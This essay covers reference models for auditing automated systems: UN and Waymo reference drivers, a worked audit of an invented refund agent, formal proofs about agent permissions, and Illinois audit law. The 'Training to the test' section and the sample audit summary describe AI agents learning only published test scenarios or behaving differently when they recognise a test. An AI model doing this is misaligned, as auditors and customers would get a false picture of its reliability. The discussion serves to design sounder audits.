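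The Fuzzy Safety Model braked unnecessarily far more often than RSS, but usually gently, whereas RSS braked hard. In some simulations, RSS caused a crash by braking. A much slower car was drifting across, and the automated car would have passed it safely at a constant speed, but it braked and the two collided. Mattas and colleagues developed the Fuzzy Safety Model, so an outside test is useful.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests the regulation's two reference drivers on 38 near-crashes, reconstructed from a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The researchers removed each real driver's reaction and let the models take over. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The first model crashed in three. It reacted in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than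 the real driver. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. Unlike people, the first driver model takes the same time to react however urgent the situation is. Many of the volunteers were young, so they probably weren't unusually careful drivers, which makes the late braking look worse.

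A reference driver that is too careful can also distort a test. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that wobbles in its lane and cuts in sharply a second or two later. A reference driver that braked for the wobble would avoid the crash, but a competent human might have seen no reason to brake then and been unable to avoid the crash once the car cut in. The automated car would then have to meet a standard that no sensible person meets.

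Real drivers also differ from one another, so a single simulated driver separates preventable from unpreventable collisions more sharply than the evidence supports. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes simulating a skilled, attentive driver many times and calling a collision preventable if the driver avoids it in a large enough share of the simulations, a threshold that still has to be chosen.

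### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built its own reference driver. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always watching the road, and they acknowledge that no real driver meets this standard all the time.

NIEON's response time depends on how fast the situation develops, which addresses the main weakness of the UN's first driver model. The clock starts when the other road user first does something surprising, as *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) explains. The response time is then

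$$t = a + b\,r$$

where $r$ is the time the surprising event takes to unfold, and $a$ and $b$ come from data on human drivers. Waymo can make the reference driver faster by lowering $a$, and does so for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

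The tests cover conflicts that someone else starts, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a delivery van. Before it opened its service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 such scenarios in simulation, many of them built from sensor data recorded on a test track. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group $G$, the automated driver $A$ could have no more collisions than the reference driver $N$:

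$$\sum_{x \in G} \mathit{crash}_A(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in G} \mathit{crash}_N(x)$$

Here $\mathit{crash}(x)$ is 1 if the driver crashes in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise. The same limit applied to events likely to cause serious injury, and both limits also applied to all vehicle conflicts as a group and to all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts as a group. If the reference driver crashed in 10 of a group's 100 scenarios, the automated driver could also crash in 10, even if they were 10 different scenarios. The grouping prevented good results with cars from making up for bad results with pedestrians.

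A scenario can't separate good drivers from bad ones if every driver avoids a crash in it, or if none does. The researchers therefore varied NIEON's response time and added scenarios to any group where this didn't significantly change the number of crashes. They also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a safety driver had taken over on the road. About a quarter were of types that the collection didn't include, and Waymo added scenarios for them.

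The automated driver met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. However, Waymo built the automated driver, the reference driver and the simulator, chose the scenarios and the value of $a$, and employed everyone who wrote the paper. The paper reports neither $a$ nor the number of collisions in each group, so an outsider can't tell whether the system passed easily or narrowly. By contrast, Olleja and colleagues could find faults in the UN's driver models because the regulation gives every parameter and the code is public.

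### The UN's 2026 regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

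Those reports don't mention reference drivers, so it is unclear whether the new regulation keeps them in any form. The change of approach makes approval less likely to depend on a single prescribed reference driver. A manufacturer could presumably still use one as evidence in its safety case, much as Waymo uses NIEON alongside other methods. Researchers also still use the older models. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, implements the Fuzzy Safety Model with Regulation No. 157's parameters.

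### A minimum outcome instead of a list of allowed actions

For a reference driver $R$ and an automated car $A$, the requirement in Regulation No. 157 is roughly

$$\forall x:\ \neg\mathit{crash}_R(x) \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{crash}_A(x)$$

In every foreseeable situation where the reference driver avoids a crash, the car must avoid it too. The car may brake earlier or later than the reference driver, or steer instead. Requiring conformance to a set of allowed traces would instead restrict each step. Mattas and colleagues prefer setting a level of performance because rules about how a car must drive can force manufacturers into poor designs.

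The regulation still needs some rules about how a car drives, in addition to the minimum outcome it must achieve. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h must normally stay at least 26.7 m behind the car in front. A car that followed at 10 m and never crashed would meet the minimum outcome but break this rule.

If the standard were a minimum outcome, the refund agent would have to do at least as well as a human clerk, but it wouldn't have to pay exactly what a reference implementation paid. This works only if people agree on which outcomes are better. Everyone prefers no crash to a crash, but the shop and the customer may disagree about whether a refund of $45 or $80 is better.

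Comparing the agent with experienced clerks is more promising for fraud. Suppose the shop gives the clerks 200 invented fraud attempts and they pay 12. It could require the agent to pay no more than 12 of the same 200. It should also require the agent to pay at least as many genuine refunds as the clerks do, because the written policy never requires it to pay. The shop would still need the reference model to check for the supervisor's approval.

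Conversations are harder to replay than cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues could replace the driver and leave the other car on its recorded path. If a clerk asks a question the agent didn't ask, the recording has no answer, so the shop needs a simulated customer. The comparison then depends on how realistic that customer is.

The human baseline may also be too low, since a trick that fools one clerk once could work on the agent repeatedly. For driving, researchers have crash records, years of filmed journeys and the physics of braking, but few companies have comparable records of how carefully their staff work.

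Some agents work in ways that no person does. If a coding agent changes 400 files in ten minutes and deletes one it should have kept, the human reference could be a careful programmer with ten minutes, a careful programmer with a month, or a careful team that reviews every change. Each would set a different minimum standard, and there is no agreement on which to use.

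## What auditors can establish with a reference model

An auditor who checks the refund agent against the shop's rules doesn't need a human baseline, because the refund model already defines what the agent may do. The result also has to convince people who trust neither the shop nor the auditor, and a reference model lets them check part of the audit themselves.

### The refund agent's audit from start to finish

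Suppose the shop hires an outside auditor in November. (All the results below are invented.) The auditor first records what the audit covers: the reference model, the event mapping, the agent's prompt and tools, and the version of the language model. For each file, the auditor stores a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. The shop doesn't have the language model's files, so the auditor can only note the version name that the provider reports. The shop also signs its readings of the policy, such as counting the 30 days up to the request, before anyone has seen a result, so that it can't pick whichever reading clears the agent.

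The auditor then obtains three months of logs, covering 30,000 refunds. The shop runs the agent behind a gate that uses the same refund model, so replaying these logs through the model can only confirm that the gate worked. The auditor therefore compares them with the shop's bank records, and the two match except for two customers whom the agent paid twice. Each time, the event mapping had recorded a timed-out payment as failed. A random sample of 300 refunds would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including either case. The shop corrects the mapping, the auditor records the new version, and a program recomputes the verdicts on all the stored traces. The logs are also enough to test rule 4. The agent picked 3,041 of the 30,000 refunds for review, which is close enough to one in ten.

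Few real customers test the limits, so the auditor also needs a replay environment. This is a copy of the agent connected to copies of its tools, with a database that the auditor can reset before each run. The auditor switches off the gate there to see what the agent would do if the gate failed.

The tests cover the 22 situations derived earlier from the refund model. In 17 of them, the customer pushes for something the model forbids. In the other five, the customer is due a refund at or near a limit, and the agent fails if it doesn't pay. The auditor runs each situation 300 times, with requests adapted from different real ones. A run counts only if it reaches the intended situation. For example, if a customer gives up before the agent has paid the first $150, the run doesn't test how the agent handles a second payment. The auditor replaces such runs and reports how many there were.

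The agent passes every run in 21 of the 22 situations. In the other, it has already paid $150 on a $300 order, and the customer wants the remaining $150 without a supervisor's approval. The agent wrongly pays in 9 of 300 runs, or 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 5.6 per cent. For a single situation, 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound for all 21 clean situations at once is about 2 per cent, because it has to allow for an error in any of the 22 situations tested.

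The report presents each violation as a replayable trace containing the starting state, the raw log lines, the event the mapping produced from each line, and the condition that failed, in this case "300 > 200, no approval". Anyone with the model can run it on the trace and get the same verdict. To dispute the finding, the shop has to identify the log line, mapping or condition it thinks is wrong. Rerunning the agent wouldn't settle the dispute, because the agent would probably behave properly the next time. A second auditor who repeated the 300 runs and found 5 or 14 violations wouldn't contradict the first.

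The auditor can also protect customers' privacy without changing any verdict. The refund model only checks whether two order numbers are the same and how many days separate two dates. The auditor can therefore replace every order number with an invented one and move all the dates in a trace by the same number of days.

The report should also describe the tests' coverage. These tests tempted the agent to break each of the five conditions on `pay_refund`, but none involved a customer with two orders. An honest summary could read:

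> We tested version 3.2 of the refund agent, with its gate switched off, against version 1.4 of the shop's refund model. The model covers identity checks, time and money limits, and the payment of refunds that are due, but not courtesy. We ran each of 22 situations 300 times with simulated customers. We detected no failures in 21 of them, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent in all 21 for simulated customers like ours. In the other situation, a request for a second payment without approval, the agent wrongly paid in 9 of the 300 runs. These results don't apply to later versions, to situations we didn't test, such as customers with two orders, or to real customers if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

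### Compared with interviews, documents and judge models

Without a reference model, the auditor would read the policy, interview staff, and have a judge model grade a sample of conversations.

| | Audit of the prose policy | Audit with a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Second auditor's verdict on the same trace | May differ, as judge models and people often disagree | The same, given the same model and mapping |
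| Situations that nobody tested | Hard to identify | A program can list them, within the model's scope |
| Whether a refusal was courteous | A person or judge model decides | A person or judge model decides |
| Access | Policy, staff, sample conversations | Also complete logs, bank records, the code of the model and mapping, and a copy of the agent |

The need for additional access is an obstacle. A company may agree to interviews but be reluctant to give an outsider its customers' records and a working copy of its agent.

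People also have to decide how to read the policy, which situations to test, what a supervisor's chat message meant, and whether a failure rate of 3 per cent is tolerable. Interviews remain useful because an accurate log can still be misleading. Suppose a supervisor admits in an interview that on busy days they approve every request without opening it. The log contains an approval for each large refund, so they all pass the model's check, and only the interview reveals that some were approved without review.

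For decisions that need judgment, the agent can at least leave a record that a program can partly check. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes this method for coding agents. The agent writes an evidence file with the inputs it relied on and its rationale. A program checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. If an input changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. No program can check the rationale, but other agents can review it and may notice something the first one missed.

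The refund agent could do the same when it offers $45 for a scratched table. A program would confirm that the photograph exists and that the price is right, and a person or judge model would assess whether $45 was fair. The rationale may not be the real reason for the agent's decision, so an auditor should treat it as a claim to examine. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the mortgage-audit company LoanLogics wants such records, in the form of an audit trail that shows why its agents made each decision.

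### Who controls the reference

In the refund audit, the shop owns the rules, the model and the agent. RISC-V separates these roles. Baum and Dockser give RISC-V International the power to name the reference model and the exact version that designers must use. Any change to what an instruction does must go through the organisation's full ratification process, but a clarification that leaves the meaning unchanged can go through a quicker one.

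Designers run the tests themselves and file the reports in a public repository. To stay listed as compatible, they must pass again each year if the tests, tools or reference have changed. A company that licenses a design can rely on the original designer's listing unless it modifies the design, in which case it has to pass the tests itself. By the same logic, a shop that buys a refund agent and rewrites its prompt couldn't rely on the supplier's audit.

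Designers can get three kinds of waiver. The first covers faulty tests, and the second covers tests that cannot run on a valid configuration of the chip. The third covers real flaws, such as a mistake that a new test exposes when the chip is already in the last stages of manufacturing. The designer must publish the flaw and either provide a remedy or justify leaving it. The designer can call the product "compatible with errata" if the next revision will conform, but must relabel it "custom" to keep the behaviour. Each waiver applies to only one test case and one version of the design.

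This treatment would suit the refund agent's second-payment flaw. The shop could publish the 3 per cent failure rate, state that a gate blocks these payments, and promise a correction in the next version. It couldn't get a waiver just because the approval rule was inconvenient.

Letting companies run their own tests is riskier for agents than for chips. A customer who doubts a chip's report can buy the chip and repeat the tests. Repeating 6,600 agent runs costs more, and the provider may have changed the language model since the original tests. An outside auditor is therefore more useful for agents than for chips. Annual tests are also too infrequent if the agent changes every month.

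### Proofs about a policy

A shop that owns its reference model could loosen a rule shortly before an audit. The auditor can look for this by asking a solver whether the new policy $P$ allows any action $x$ that lies outside a boundary $B$, such as the previous version:

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge \neg B(x)$$

A solver can check whether a new policy allows any action that the old one forbids. If such an action exists, the solver returns an example. For instance, if someone had deleted the rule that a refund can't exceed the order's price, the solver could return a refund of $81 on an $80 order. AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview in December 2026, shows teams which recorded tool calls a rule change would block before they accept the change, as Pogorelec reports.

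The chip company NVIDIA applies such comparisons to agents' permissions in OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents in isolation. Agents that work for hours may request more access as they go (NVIDIA, 2026). In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) considers ordinary permission review unworkable at this scale and presents the comparison as a "containment query" for the solver Z3. The method builds on earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the policy prover either establishes that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies a concrete action that exceeds it.

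Suppose the refund agent asks for permission to add notes to orders, and someone drafts a rule that lets it write to any part of an order record. If the boundary allows writing only to the notes, the prover could return a request that changes the price of order A173. A tester might never try that request. The proof covers every action in the prover's model and doesn't depend on sample sizes or on how the agent behaves when it recognises a test.

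The proof doesn't establish that the boundary is right. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* gives an example in which a policy is proven to restrict access to stored data, but someone then puts the access token in a public code repository. The proof also doesn't cover the software that enforces the policy, which in OpenShell is a separate component called the supervisor. It doesn't show what an agent will do with its permissions, either. An agent with permission to pay refunds of up to $200 could pay one to everyone who asks.

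Permissions for single requests also can't express "identity before order". Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, Amazon's policy language, partly as a step towards policies about sequences. Another reason is that a program can always decide whether one Cedar policy allows more than another.

Other proofs cover the enforcement software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the software around it enforces the policy whatever the AI does. This guarantee is strong because it needs no assumptions about the language model, but it holds only for events that the researchers have modelled. *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof usually closes only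 one of these gaps, so an auditor should also send forbidden requests to the running system and look for ways to reach a tool without passing through the gate.

### What the audit laws require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to examine their compliance and internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California and New York also require published frameworks, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)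 notes that neither state requires independent audits, so outsiders there have no comparable check on whether developers keep their published commitments.

An Illinois auditor will therefore mostly check a company's procedures, and the law doesn't require a reference model. But a program could check some of the law's requirements. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days. Both rules concern the order and dates of events, like those in the refund policy. Deciding whether a developer has "substantially complied", or whether its safeguards are adequate, takes judgment.

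Auditors could do more with the requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework that no agent inside the company would copy a model's weights without approval from two people, an auditor could check that promise with a program and a complete log. The engrossed text gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but it also lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying. An auditor might then have to run the program on the company's premises and publish only the verdicts, so outsiders couldn't replay the log.

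The same text requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes a summary easier to process, but a program can't check a claim such as "the risk is low" unless someone defines what would make it false.

Companies are also developing common formats for agents' rules. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026) announces a talk by Mehrnoosh Sameki of Microsoft about two open-source projects. ASSERT turns plain-language requirements into executable tests, and the Agent Control Specification defines points at which software can apply a policy, including user input, tool calls and the final reply. NVIDIA has donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. These efforts could make audits of different agents easier to compare, but someone still has to write the equivalent of the Sail model for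 each kind of work, because a common format doesn't determine which actions an agent should be allowed to take.

### Training to the test

A developer who has the reference model can generate as many practice tests as the auditor can. Training on these tests does no harm if the agent learns to follow the rules wherever they apply, but it may learn to follow them only in the 22 situations in the audit. Anthropic had this problem when it trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test.

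The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the rules but keeping the scenarios secret until the developer has frozen the agent's version. Publishing a hash of the scenario file before the first run lets the auditor prove later that nobody changed the tests to suit the results. The auditor can also compare the agent's failure rates on published and new scenarios. If it fails 0.5 per cent of the published tests and 4 per cent of equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the published tests.

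New scenarios from the same generator may still resemble the old ones too closely, because the agent could have learned how the simulated customers write. So some requests should come from real conversations that the developer hasn't used in training. A shop with thousands of past refunds can supply these, but they are much harder to get for an agent that nobody has used yet.

### What a pass means and who sets the standard

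Buyers may read a pass as a judgement of the agent's character. An agent that satisfied every condition in the refund model could still lie to a customer about why a parcel was late, since the model allows any reply. The certificate should therefore name the model and its version, list the exclusions beside the result, and avoid words such as "safe" or "trustworthy". I think this only partly solves the problem, because many buyers will see the label and never read the exclusions. Baum and Dockser's warning that a pass doesn't show compliance has the same weakness, since the product still carries the word "compatible".

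Whoever writes the model also sets the standard. If the model had faithfully translated the shop's original policy, an agent that refused everyone would have passed. Illinois has a similar problem, because each developer writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. An independent owner helps, but independence is a matter of degree. RISC-V International controls its tests, but the document history of its testing rules lists one of the two original authors, Allen Baum, under Esperanto, a company that designs RISC-V chips.

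Publishing the model lets outsiders find its faults, as researchers did with the UN's reference drivers. Most customers can't read the code, but they can judge examples. A consumer group could submit a trace in which a customer asks for a valid refund on day 12 and the agent politely declines, and the shop would have to publish whether the model passed it. If it did, the auditor could report that the agent followed the rules and add, as a separate opinion, that the rules were unfair.
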